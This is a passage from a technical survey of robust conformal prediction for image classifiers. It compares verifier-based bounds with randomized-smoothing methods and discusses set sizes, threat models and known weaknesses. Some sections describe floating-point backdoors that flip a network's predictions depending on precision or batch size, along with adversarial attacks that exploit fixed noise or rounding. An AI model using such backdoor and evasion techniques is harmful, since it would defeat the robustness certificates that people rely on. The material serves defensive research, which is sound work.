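The bound depends only on the fraction 0.6 and the ratio ε/σ, so the defender computes it once for all inputs and labels. CAS and robust calibration with a verifier both need at least one bound for each calibration example. BinCP also gives identical sets whether it accounts for the attack during calibration or at test time, because its upper and lower bounds undo each other exactly. A verifier's bounds generally don't have this property.

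Yes/no answers also need fewer samples, because the exact confidence interval for a fraction, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is usually narrower than Hoeffding's. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that about 150 copies per input are enough for small prediction sets on CIFAR-10. BinCP can also use raw logits, which CAS and RSCP+ cannot, because its score doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. BinCP still divides its allowance for sampling failures among all calibration examples and labels, so the intervals widen when there are many of either.

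### One noisy copy

RCP1, from the single-sample paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues, removes the sampling error by estimating nothing. The defender adds noise once to each calibration example and once to the test input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy scores. They are exchangeable because every input receives independent noise from the same distribution. To withstand attacks, RCP1 only has to calibrate at a higher coverage level. The argument bounds the coverage probability instead of any individual score:

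1. For a given clean test input, let p be the probability, over its noise, that the set contains the true label. The average of p over inputs and calibration sets is at least the coverage used for calibration.
2. An attack of size ε can lower p to no less than c(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).
3. The function c is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so the average of c(p) is at least c of the average.
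4. Since c also increases with p, coverage under attack is at least c of the calibration coverage.

Line 3 lets the method work without knowing p for any input. Suppose p is 1 for half the inputs and 0.8 for the rest, with ε/σ = 0.5. Under attack, p stays at 1 for the first half and falls to no less than 0.634 for the rest, so the average is at least 0.817. Applying the formula to the original average of 0.9 gives 0.783, which is a safe underestimate.

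To guarantee 90% under attack, the defender reverses the calculation and calibrates at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5) = Φ(1.782) ≈ 0.963

With 1,000 calibration examples, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest noisy score to the 964th. The sets vary more between draws of noise than BinCP's do with 150 copies.

The higher level also requires more calibration data. At ε/σ = 1.5, the level is 99.73%, and a finite threshold requires at least 369 calibration examples. The CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet image classifier used only about 205, which is why RCP1 returned all ten labels at ε = 0.75 with σ = 0.5.

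### Reported set sizes

The next table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for 90% coverage with the score 1 − f(x)_y. All three methods used ResNet-110 networks trained on images with the same amount of noise. CAS and BinCP used 2,000 noisy copies per input, while RCP1 used one.

| σ | ε | CAS | BinCP | RCP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 2.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 4.18 |
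| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 5.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 10 |

The columns for CAS and BinCP come from one paper and those for RCP1 from another, with different calibration sets, so small differences mean little. BinCP has the smallest sets throughout, but it needs 2,000 times as many runs of the network as RCP1. In the RCP1 paper's test, BinCP's sets averaged about 3.1 labels with 150 copies at σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25. With 30 copies, they included nearly every label. RCP1's sets are about as large as BinCP's with 70 to 110 copies.

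On ImageNet, RCP1's prediction sets with a ResNet averaged 34 labels at radius 0.25, 98 at 0.5 and 275 at 0.75. Set sizes varied widely, and at radius 0.25, 29% of the sets had five labels or fewer, few enough for a person to use. The BinCP paper gives its ImageNet results only as graphs, but in the RCP1 paper's tests, the two methods produced sets of similar size when BinCP used 64 to 128 copies.

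BinCP also outperformed RSCP+ with PTT on CIFAR-10. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski objected to Yan and colleagues' use of 5,250 labelled images for tuning and calibration, and repeated the test with about 380.

### Comparisons with verifiers

Both of the later papers also compare their sets with a verifier's. Jeary and colleagues reported verifier sets averaging about 4.45 labels for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.02. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski find that BinCP's sets are less than half that size at the same radius. They add that, with σ = 0.12, BinCP's sets grow to the verifier's size only at a radius of about 0.5. Their tables contradict this value of σ, because with σ = 0.12 and the APS score, every set already contained all ten labels at radius 0.37. The claim holds for the larger noise levels in the table above, where BinCP's sets averaged about 3.5 labels at radius 0.5.

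Zargarbashi and colleagues compare RCP1 with published CIFAR-10 results for verifiers and for the Lipschitz-based method of Massena and colleagues. RCP1 gave smaller prediction sets at the small radii compared, for both 90% and 95% coverage.

Neither paper ran a verifier on its own network, so these comparisons reflect both the tightness of the bounds and the quality of the classifier. The difference in classifiers is especially large for RCP1, which used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters to remove the noise, followed by a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy on clean images. A classifier this accurate would produce small sets with almost any method. Smoothing has the practical advantage that it can use such a classifier, since the defender needs only the model's outputs, but the small sets are little evidence of which bound is tighter on a given network. In Jeary and colleagues'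 own test against RSCP+, the verifier did better.

### Attacks in other norms

Jeary and colleagues describe smoothing-based methods as limited to ℓ2 attacks and classification. This is true of RSCP and RSCP+, but not of BinCP or RCP1. RSCP's inventors named other norms and regression as open problems.

The ℓ2 size of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 size, so a guarantee from Gaussian noise for an ℓ2 ball also covers the ℓ1 ball of the same radius. Uniform noise can give a tighter bound against ℓ1 attacks. If it spreads each coordinate over an interval of width 2λ, an ℓ1 attack of size ε changes the fraction of noisy copies that pass a test by at most ε/(2λ). For uniform noise with standard deviation 0.25, the width is 0.866, so an attack of size 0.25 can lower a fraction of 0.6 to no less than 0.311. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the bound is 0.228. One variant of uniform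 smoothing lets the defender compute the fraction without sampling error. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that this variant gave much smaller prediction sets than Gaussian noise at every ℓ1 radius they tested.

BinCP also handles binary data, using noise that flips bits at random. For other combinations of norm and noise, the RCP1 paper adapts a general method. This method bounds how fast the fraction can change at each point along the path from the clean input to the attacked one, then adds up these changes.

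An ℓ2 guarantee also covers ℓ∞ attacks, which verifiers handle directly, if its radius is large enough. If an attacker changes each of d coordinates by at most ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is at most √d × ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 fits in an ℓ2 radius of about 0.055. All the methods in the table can protect against an attack of that size with small sets. But an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.1, larger than any in the table. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so even an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.39.

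The conversion is sound but loose, because the larger ball contains many changes that the attacker cannot make. An ℓ2 radius of 0.055 allows a change of 0.055 to a single coordinate, which is 55 times the ℓ∞ limit. This factor is much smaller for inputs with few coordinates, and is only 4 for an input with 16 coordinates.

### Regression and segmentation

RCP1's proof uses only the probability that the set contains the true answer, so the set can just as well be an interval. With conformalized quantile regression, the defender adds noise once to each calibration input, computes the usual scores, and takes the threshold q at the higher coverage level. For a received input x̃ with fresh noise v, the interval is

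[f_low(x̃ + v) − q, f_high(x̃ + v) + q]

For ε/σ = 0.5 and a target of 90%, the calibration level is again 96.3%. Zargarbashi and colleagues report no regression experiment, so it is unclear how the intervals would compare with a verifier's.

One test of the idea used image segmentation, where a model marks the regions of a street scene that may contain a certain kind of object. The goal was to miss at most 15% of the object's pixels on average, even under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.06. To meet this goal, the robust version marked 11.0% of the image as possibly containing a car, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary version. For pedestrians, the robust version marked 25.2% and the ordinary version 18.9%.

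## What each guarantee promises and how it can fail

Verifier-based and smoothing-based methods both guarantee robust coverage of at least 1 − α, but under different premises. A sound verifier gives a deterministic bound on the network itself, so the only randomness in the coverage guarantee comes from the draw of the data. A smoothing bound applies to the network combined with random noise, which adds a second source of randomness.

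| | VRCP | RSCP+, CAS, BinCP | RCP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The network itself | An average, distribution or percentile over noisy copies | The network run on one noisy copy |
| Chance besides the data | None | Sampling error | The noise on the test input |
| How the method allows for this chance | No allowance needed | Gives up part of α | Averages coverage over the noise |
| What the attacker must not know | Nothing | The test noise | The test noise |

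### Noise that has to stay unknown

RCP1's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the calibration data, the noise added to them and the threshold, as long as the noise on the test input stays unknown until the attacker has chosen x̃. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that fixed noise breaks the guarantee. If the attacker knows the noise vector v, the score becomes S(x̃ + v, y), the ordinary network's score at a shifted input, and the attacker can search for a bad x̃ as if there were no smoothing. Research code often fixes the random seed to make results reproducible, and a deployed system that kept this setting would lose the guarantee.

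Methods that use many noisy copies also need fresh noise. Their confidence intervals assume that the noise is independent of the input, which is false if the attacker picks the input after seeing the noise. The guarantee doesn't bound the effect of such an attack, although fooling 2,000 known copies at once is harder than fooling one.

Fresh noise also gives an attacker several chances to make RCP1 miss the true label if the system accepts the same image repeatedly. If RCP1 covers the true label of an attacked image with probability 0.8, it has only a 33% chance of covering that label in each of five submissions. VRCP returns the same set each time the image is submitted.

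The random number generator used for smoothing is another weak point. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attackers who tamper with the generator so that the noise no longer has the assumed distribution. This can make the certified radius too large, which hides real attacks, or too small, which makes the system less useful.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

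Proofs about verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. This rounding means the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting before adding gives 1, as does 64-bit arithmetic in either order.

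Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors from sums like this one. They gave a digit classifier extra neurons that detect the precision or order of the computation and then change the predicted label. One of their networks had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had 98.11% accuracy when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled one. A defender could easily calibrate in batches and then answer queries one at a time.

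Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN with branch and bound. All of them detected the backdoor that depends on batch size but missed the one triggered by a different precision and the hardest of those triggered by a different order of operations. They conclude that a verifier's bounds can be correct for the network in exact arithmetic and still not hold for the deployed network. Bound propagation would be sound in practice if the deployed system always performed its operations in the same order and the verifier followed that order, with the same precision and rounding rules.

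These backdoors require control over the weights, which the attacker in robust conformal prediction does not have. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested networks with and without such tampering. The test used a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found certified inputs that the real network classified differently after a tiny change:

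| Precision | Size of the change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The search targeted inputs right next to a decision boundary, so these cases show that certificates can fail but not that they often do. At the radii normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, an attack on certified test images found no failures in 32-bit arithmetic. The margin is smaller in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest failure radius is almost half the 0.02 radius that Jeary and colleagues used for two of their image collections.

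The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights of the MNIST network, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it magnifies rounding errors about a million times. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The attack refuted 24 of these certificates, and 370 (7.9%) on a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network. A defender who downloads a network from an untrusted source should therefore worry about rounding much more than one who trained the network themselves.

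According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), CROWN has the same weakness. Smoothing has it too. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs models that the standard smoothing procedure certifies at chosen points even though there are adversarial examples nearby. It also gives a corrected procedure that adds negligible computation for image classification. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) attacks both kinds of certificate and proposes fixing them with interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

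If rounding changes any score by at most r, conformal prediction can account for it by adding r to every worst-case score or subtracting r from every best-case score. This restores the inequality that the coverage proofs need. With r = 0.00001, it would rarely change a prediction set. Proving that a limit r holds throughout the ball is difficult, but Murray's certifier does this for simple ReLU networks.

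### Errors in the verifier's code

Programming mistakes can also make a verifier unsound, and they are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most difficult cases. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou verified every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test cases with known answers by training 26 small networks to misclassify 206 planted inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. The planted inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that strong attacks with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps did not find them. Any verifier that declares such a case safe must contain an error. Three verifiers made this mistake: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

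The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, the library that Jeary and colleagues used for VRCP. Its code for average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean, returned wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a step other than its own width. The developers have since fixed this. The two CIFAR networks in the VRCP experiments use average pooling, but Jeary and colleagues do not give the step size. If they kept PyTorch's default, which equals the window's width, the error did not affect their results.

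Wrong answers were still common in the 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 62 incorrect or unsupported results from three of the seven tools in the main track, 55 of them from one tool. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had none among the 2,575 cases it solved. That is encouraging for VRCP, though the organisers could detect an error only when another tool produced a valid counterexample or the answer was known in advance.

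Rounding made some counterexamples violate the property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of incorrect results rose from 62 to 495. Such a small difference can flip a yes/no verdict, but it moves a bound on a conformal score only slightly, and the prediction set changes only if that bound is right at the threshold.

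### The verified network and the deployed one

A correct verifier doesn't help if it analyses a different network from the one in use. Preprocessing can easily cause this mistake. Jeary and colleagues standardise the TinyImageNet images by subtracting 0.5 from each colour value and dividing by 0.5, which doubles the difference between any two images. An attack of size 0.02 on the original image therefore has size 0.04 after standardisation, so the verifier must either include this step in the network or use the larger radius.

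Their CIFAR networks also contain dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Software normally disables it afterwards, but a network left in training mode would give random outputs that the verifier's bounds do not cover. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, also produces a different network, so a defender who plans to quantize should do so before calibration and verify the quantized version. If that version uses only integer arithmetic, it avoids floating-point rounding.

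A mismatch between the verified and deployed networks matters more for VRCP's robust calibration variant than for its robust inference variant. Robust calibration scores the test input with the deployed network, so that network must match the verified one. Robust inference instead uses the verifier to compute best-case scores for the test input. If these scores and the calibration scores both come from the full-precision network, the prediction sets remain valid even if a quantized copy makes the system's other predictions.

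### What a faulty verifier costs

Jeary and colleagues assume that every bound is valid. A short argument, not from their paper, shows how much coverage can fall if some bounds are wrong.

For robust calibration, let W(x, y) be the worst-case score that the verifier computes for a clean example, and let M(x, y) again be the exact maximum. Suppose W is too low (W < M) with probability at most η for a fresh clean example.

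1. If the verifier treats all clean examples alike, its reports W_1, …, W_n and W(X, Y) are exchangeable, whether they are right or wrong. Hence W(X, Y) ≤ q⊤ with probability at least 1 − α.
2. With probability at least 1 − η, M(X, Y) ≤ W(X, Y).
3. When both inequalities hold, S(x̃, Y) ≤ M(X, Y) ≤ W(X, Y) ≤ q⊤ for every x̃ in the ball, so no attack can remove the true label.
4. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most α + η.

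This gives

P[Y ∈ C_ε(x̃) for every x̃ ∈ B_ε(X)] ≥ 1 − α − η

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, coverage is at least 89%, and calibrating at α = 0.09 would raise this bound to 90%. Errors on the calibration set need no separate allowance, because they affect the threshold in the same way that an error on a fresh example affects its score.

An error is also harmless unless the threshold lies between the reported score and the true one. With the earlier threshold of 0.66, reporting 0.60 changes nothing if the true maximum is 0.64, but lets an attacker remove the label if it is 0.70. The loss of coverage is at most the probability that W ≤ q⊤ < M, which may be much smaller than η.

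Unlike the original theorem, the argument requires treating all examples the same way. A defender who spends extra computation only on calibration examples near the threshold loses this protection against errors, because the fresh example would not get the same treatment. The original theorem still applies, but only if every calibration bound is valid.

For robust inference, the verifier runs on the attacked input, so η has to be the probability that the verifier fails anywhere in the ball, meaning that some x̃ in B_ε(X) has a reported best-case score above the clean score S(X, Y). Suppose the verifier fails only when a certain pixel is exactly 0.5. This may happen in one clean image out of 10,000, but an attacker can set the pixel to 0.5 whenever its original value is close enough. Robust calibration is safer when the verifier's code is new or poorly tested, because the attacker's input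 never reaches the verifier.

Attack programs can help estimate η for robust calibration. The defender runs them on fresh clean examples and checks whether any score they find exceeds the verifier's bound. If 3,000 examples reveal no error, the defender can be 95% confident that errors these attacks can expose affect fewer than about 0.1% of examples. The attacks would still miss errors like those in SoundnessBench.

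### Attacks outside the ball

All of these guarantees cover only changes within the chosen ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, emphasise that an attacker may measure changes in a different norm. By the conversion in the previous section, an ℓ2 guarantee of radius 0.03 for a CIFAR-10 image covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 0.0005. Slightly rotating or shifting an image usually changes many pixels by large amounts, so the result falls outside such small balls in every norm.

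The radii in the VRCP experiments are also small compared with the steps in which image files store colour. An ordinary file uses 256 levels per colour value, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change is 1/255, or about 0.004. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.001 that Jeary and colleagues tested therefore contains no other image that such a file could store. Within their ℓ2 ball of radius 0.03, an attacker could change at most 58 of the 3,072 values by one level each. These limits don't apply if the attacker can submit unrounded numbers directly.

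### Promises about most perturbations

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, protect against most perturbations instead of all. They assume that the perturbation δ is random and independent of the data, and require only

P[Y ∈ C(X + δ)] ≥ 1 − α

where the probability includes the draw of δ. Their algorithm, aPRCP, uses two quantiles. For each calibration example it draws many random perturbations and takes a high quantile of the resulting scores, then takes a high quantile of these values across examples as the threshold. For 90% coverage, it could use the 94.7% quantile over perturbations and the 95% quantile over examples, since 0.947 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

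This guarantee suits accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, but an attacker can exploit the exceptions. Suppose every image has a region filling 1% of its perturbation ball where the true label drops out of the prediction set. A perturbation drawn uniformly from the ball lands there 1% of the time, but an attacker who finds the region can always use it, so coverage could be 99% under random noise and zero under attack. The guarantee's advantage is that it allows smaller prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, Ghosh and colleagues found that RSCP's coverage far exceeded the target and its sets were larger than aPRCP's.

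They also describe a simpler version that adds a fixed amount to the threshold and allows a random perturbation to raise the score by more than that amount with probability η. For 90% coverage and η = 0.05, it calibrates at 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%. This treats coverage as the product of the two probabilities, which is justified if the two kinds of failure are independent. If they always affect different examples, coverage could be as low as 89.7%, so it is safer to add the failure rates, as in the derivation above, and calibrate at 95%.

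*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) calibrates on examples that an attack program has altered. Coverage rose or fell steadily with the strength of this calibration attack, and one strength kept coverage close to the target for a range of test attacks. If the test attacker uses the same program at the same strength, the attacked scores are exchangeable and ordinary conformal prediction applies. This argument fails against a better attack, because the program finds only a lower bound on each worst-case score.

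Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2026 paper on the price of robustness deliberately allows a controlled rate of failure. It replaces a computationally demanding smoothing certificate for a classifier's top label with a faster test, calibrated so that on average at most a fraction α of inputs pass even though an attack has changed their label. On ImageNet with α = 0.05 and radius 0.14, the test certified 56% of images with one run of the network per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 runs per image. The guarantee does not apply to any particular image or class, so the failures may be concentrated in one group.

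### What neither approach gives

Like ordinary conformal prediction, neither approach guarantees coverage for each individual input or protects against a natural change in the whole distribution. Suppose a robust method covers 95% of daytime photographs and 45% of night photographs, and night photographs make up 10% of the calibration data. Overall coverage is 90%. If half of all photographs are later taken at night, coverage falls to 70%, even though nobody has altered the photographs. A robust method helps only if each new input lies within ε of an input drawn from the old distribution.

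Both approaches also assume clean calibration data, but a defender can correct for a limited number of corrupted examples. If an attacker controls at most m examples, replacing their scores with very low ones lowers the threshold by at most m places in the ranking. With 4,500 examples and α = 0.1, taking the 4,096th smallest score instead of the 4,051st protects against 45 corrupted examples, but this means calibrating for about 91% coverage instead of 90%. The correction works for both verified and smoothed scores, but the defender needs a reliable upper bound on the number of corrupted examples.

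### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure and may give users a false sense of safety. A classifier's certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same for nearby inputs, but not that the label is correct or the input is clean. An attacker may already have moved the input into a region where the classifier is consistently wrong, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong label. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives the same answer with probability 0.75 for every input is certified everywhere but useless. They add that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, and that users who trust the word "guaranteed" may neglect other security measures.

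Cullen and colleagues also present the opposing view, which is that a certificate improves security if it rules out some attacks, even if it leaves others open, and that the methods are currently meant for technical users who can understand their limits. They accept that partial protection has value, but answer that people without technical knowledge will also rely on these claims, so researchers should state the threat model and its limits clearly.

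Their main objection is weaker for robust conformal prediction, because its guarantee concerns the true label. Suppose the constant classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.75 and divides the rest equally among nine other labels, and all ten labels are equally common. Nine in ten calibration examples then score about 0.97, so a 90% target would put every label in every prediction set. The guarantee would hold, and the size of the sets would show that the classifier is useless. The warning about helping attackers also matters less, since the threat model already assumes they know the weights and can compute the bounds themselves. But a prediction set still does not reveal whether someone has altered the input, and the objection about attacks outside the ball still applies fully.

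## How large the robust sets are

Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP on three datasets of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels. Its prediction sets were smaller on average than those of the smoothing methods they compared it with, but later papers on smoothing report the opposite ranking.

### The image experiments

Jeary and colleagues trained one convolutional network per dataset, each with four to six layers of weights. The networks were weak by current standards, with top-label test accuracy of 76.5% on CIFAR-10, 55.7% on CIFAR-100 and 29.7% on TinyImageNet. The training data included no noisy or attacked images because the researchers assumed that the attack radius was not known in advance.

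Each of 50 random splits used 4,500 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. PTT, the transformation that reshapes scores before smoothing, used another 500 images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed ℓ2 ball. It ran for 100 steps, with a radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. The smoothing methods averaged over 1,024 noisy copies of each image. The table gives coverage and average set size under attack.

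| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.878 / 1.72 | 0.890 / 6.70 | 0.886 / 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 1.000 / 10 | 1.000 / 100 | 1.000 / 200 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 0.983 / 8.36 ± 0.78 | 0.925 / 26.4 ± 9.7 | 0.931 / 90.6 ± 20.1 |
| VRCP-I | 0.986 / 4.45 | 0.971 / 22.5 | 0.958 / 72.5 |
| VRCP-C | 0.995 / 5.02 | 0.983 / 23.7 | 0.965 / 77.8 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals for the average over splits. For the other methods they are below 0.4 labels.

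A second test on CIFAR-10 used an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.001. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 87.2% of attacked images with 1.74 labels on average, VRCP-I covered 94.7% with 2.26, and VRCP-C covered 93.1% with 2.34. These sets are small, but the radius is also small, at about a quarter of one colour level if CIFAR-10 pixels run from 0 to 1. That range seems likely, since the paper mentions rescaling only for TinyImageNet. The PGD attack's step size of 1/255 was almost four times the radius, so every step would have moved the image to a corner of the ball.

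### Why the PTT averages vary so much

VRCP's prediction sets are clearly smaller than PTT's only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the confidence interval for PTT runs from 16.7 to 36.1 labels and includes the averages of both VRCP variants. On TinyImageNet, the interval runs from 70.6 to 110.7 labels and also includes both VRCP averages.

The intervals are wide because PTT either works or fails completely. Jeary and colleagues observe that it gives reasonable sets in some splits and every label in others. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each happens. On CIFAR-100, a half-width of 9.7 over 50 splits implies a standard deviation of about 35 labels between splits. Suppose a fraction p of the splits return all 100 labels and the rest return s labels on average. Then

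100p + (1 − p)s = 26.4

(100 − s)√(p(1 − p)) = 35

The solution is p ≈ 0.18 and s ≈ 10. The same calculation for the other collections gives:

| Collection | Splits that return every label | Average set in the other splits | VRCP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 75% | about 3.6 | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 18% | about 10 | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet | about 30% | about 43 | 72.5 |

These estimates also reproduce the published confidence intervals for coverage, which the calculation did not use. They suggest that when PTT worked, its sets were smaller than VRCP's on all three datasets, and less than half as large on CIFAR-100.

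The failures probably happen because the transformation is so steep. PTT centres its sigmoid on the rank of the true 90% quantile. With only 500 extra examples to rank against, that rank has a standard error of about 0.013, and an error of that size moves the transformed value from 0.5 to about 0.005 or 0.995. When the value is near 1, RSCP+'s allowances take the threshold past the maximum score of 1, so every label enters the set.

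A defender would notice such a failure before deployment, but redrawing the 500 examples until the sets look small would mean choosing the threshold after seeing the calibration data. A valid remedy is to choose the transformation using separate labelled images and then calibrate on images that have not been used before.

### How much of the extra size is necessary

On clean images, ordinary conformal prediction covers about 90% of true labels. The PGD attack reduced coverage only to 87.8% on CIFAR-10. Yet VRCP's sets were more than two and a half times as large as the ordinary ones, and they missed the true label in at most 1.4% of cases, when 10% was allowed.

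Robust calibration differs from ordinary conformal prediction only in its higher threshold. VRCP-C covered 99.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so its sets are about as large as those an ordinary method would give if set to at least 99.5% coverage. Setting the ordinary method to about 92% or 93% would have been enough to withstand this particular attack. VRCP-C's sets are larger because its proof also covers every other attack in the ball.

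With a complete verifier, VRCP-C's coverage against the strongest possible attack would be almost exactly 90%. Its measured coverage on CIFAR-10 is 9.5 percentage points higher, which only loose bounds or a weak attack can explain. PGD is probably close to the strongest attack here, because a network is nearly linear in such a small ball, and the usual loss, −log f(x)_y, rises whenever the score 1 − f(x)_y does. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from loose bounds. The excess over 90% is 8.3 points on CIFAR-100, 6.5 on TinyImageNet and 3.1 in the ℓ∞ test.

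The two CIFAR-10 tests support this reading. The ℓ∞ attack reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction slightly more than the ℓ2 attack did, yet VRCP-I's sets averaged 2.26 labels for ℓ∞ and 4.45 for ℓ2. If the network's real sensitivity determined the size of the sets, the two averages would be similar.

A likely reason is that bound propagation computes each neuron's interval separately. A neuron in the first layer of a convolutional network depends on only a small patch of the image. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on one patch, but cannot do this to all patches at once. The verifier nevertheless allows for the full perturbation at every neuron. For a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which holds 27 numbers, a neuron with weights w can move by 0.03‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 test and by at most 0.001 × √27 × ‖w‖₂, or about 0.005‖w‖₂, in the ℓ∞ test. The ℓ2 intervals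 are thus almost six times as wide, and wider intervals leave more neurons unstable.

A defender can bound the looseness by calibrating twice, once with the verifier's worst-case scores and once with the highest scores an attack finds. The second threshold carries no guarantee, but even a complete verifier could not produce a lower one. The difference in set size between the two thresholds is therefore the most that a better verifier could shrink the sets.

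### Where the extra labels come from

Some of the growth would remain with a complete verifier, because the network's scores change within the ball. Robust inference also scores each label at the input in the ball most favourable to it. At a threshold of 0.45, an ordinary set can hold only one label, since two labels cannot both have a probability of 0.55, but a robust set can hold several labels that each reach 0.55 at a different point of the ball. Any of those points could be the clean image, so the robust set must include all of these labels to guarantee that it contains the clean image's set.

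Bounding each logit separately before computing probabilities can add further labels to the set, as in the cat-and-dog example. Jeary and colleagues do not say how their code carried the bounds through the softmax, so it is unclear how much this contributed to their set sizes.

An attack can also enlarge a robust set without removing the true label. The attacked input x̃ can be up to ε away from the clean input, and the defender allows for another ε around x̃, so the bounds can cover points 2ε away from the clean input. In the two-input network, a complete verifier returned {cat} for the clean input (0.5, 0). The strongest attack on "cat" moves the input to (0.5, −0.5). The new ball includes the point (1, −1), where the output f is −1 and "dog" scores only 0.269, so the set becomes {cat, dog} even though the verifier is exact.

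Robust calibration uses no ball at test time, but an attack can enlarge its prediction sets too. The attack lowers the score of "dog" from 0.731 to 0.5, which is below the raised threshold of 0.66 from the earlier example, so "dog" also enters this set. Average set sizes would therefore probably be smaller on clean images than in the table.

### Which approach gives smaller sets

Jeary and colleagues conclude that VRCP gives much smaller sets than the state of the art in every case. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who introduced the one-sample method RCP1, write that smoothing gives smaller sets than deterministic methods. The two claims are based on different networks and smoothing methods.

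The VRCP comparison used the same network for both approaches, which isolates the effect of the bounding method but puts smoothing at a disadvantage. Smoothing normally uses networks trained on noisy images, which tolerate enough noise to keep the shift ε/σ small. A network trained without noise would probably classify images that noisy badly. The number of noisy copies also mattered. The test used 1,024, four times as many as earlier papers, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski estimate that the older smoothing methods need about 10,000 to keep their sets acceptably small.

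Jeary and colleagues also left out CAS, the smoothing method that uses the whole distribution of noisy scores, because neither its paper nor its code was available to them. Massena and colleagues included it when they repeated the VRCP benchmark with their own Lipschitz-based method, and judged CAS the best of the competing methods overall. They ran CAS on a ResNet-50, a much deeper network than the one they retrained for VRCP, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the bound from the effect of the network.

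The evidence for smoothing has the opposite weakness, since RCP1's most favourable comparison used a large vision transformer. Its results with a ResNet trained on noise are more informative. With one noisy copy per image, RCP1's CIFAR-10 sets averaged 2.16 labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.06, less than half of VRCP-I's 4.45 at half that radius. However, the ResNet has 110 layers and the VRCP network has four. Someone free to choose the network benefits from this difference, because smoothing works with deep networks, while current verifiers give useful bounds mainly for small ones.

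Nobody has published a test of RCP1 on VRCP's networks, but the coverage figures allow a rough comparison. Both RCP1 and VRCP-C are ordinary conformal prediction at a higher coverage level. With σ = 2ε, RCP1 has to calibrate at 96.3%, while VRCP-C's thresholds correspond to at least 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 98.3% on CIFAR-100 and 96.5% on TinyImageNet. RCP1 would therefore have an advantage on the first two datasets and almost none on the third, if noise did not harm networks that weren't trained for it. On CIFAR-10 the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.06, or about 15 of the 256 colour levels, which could cancel the advantage.

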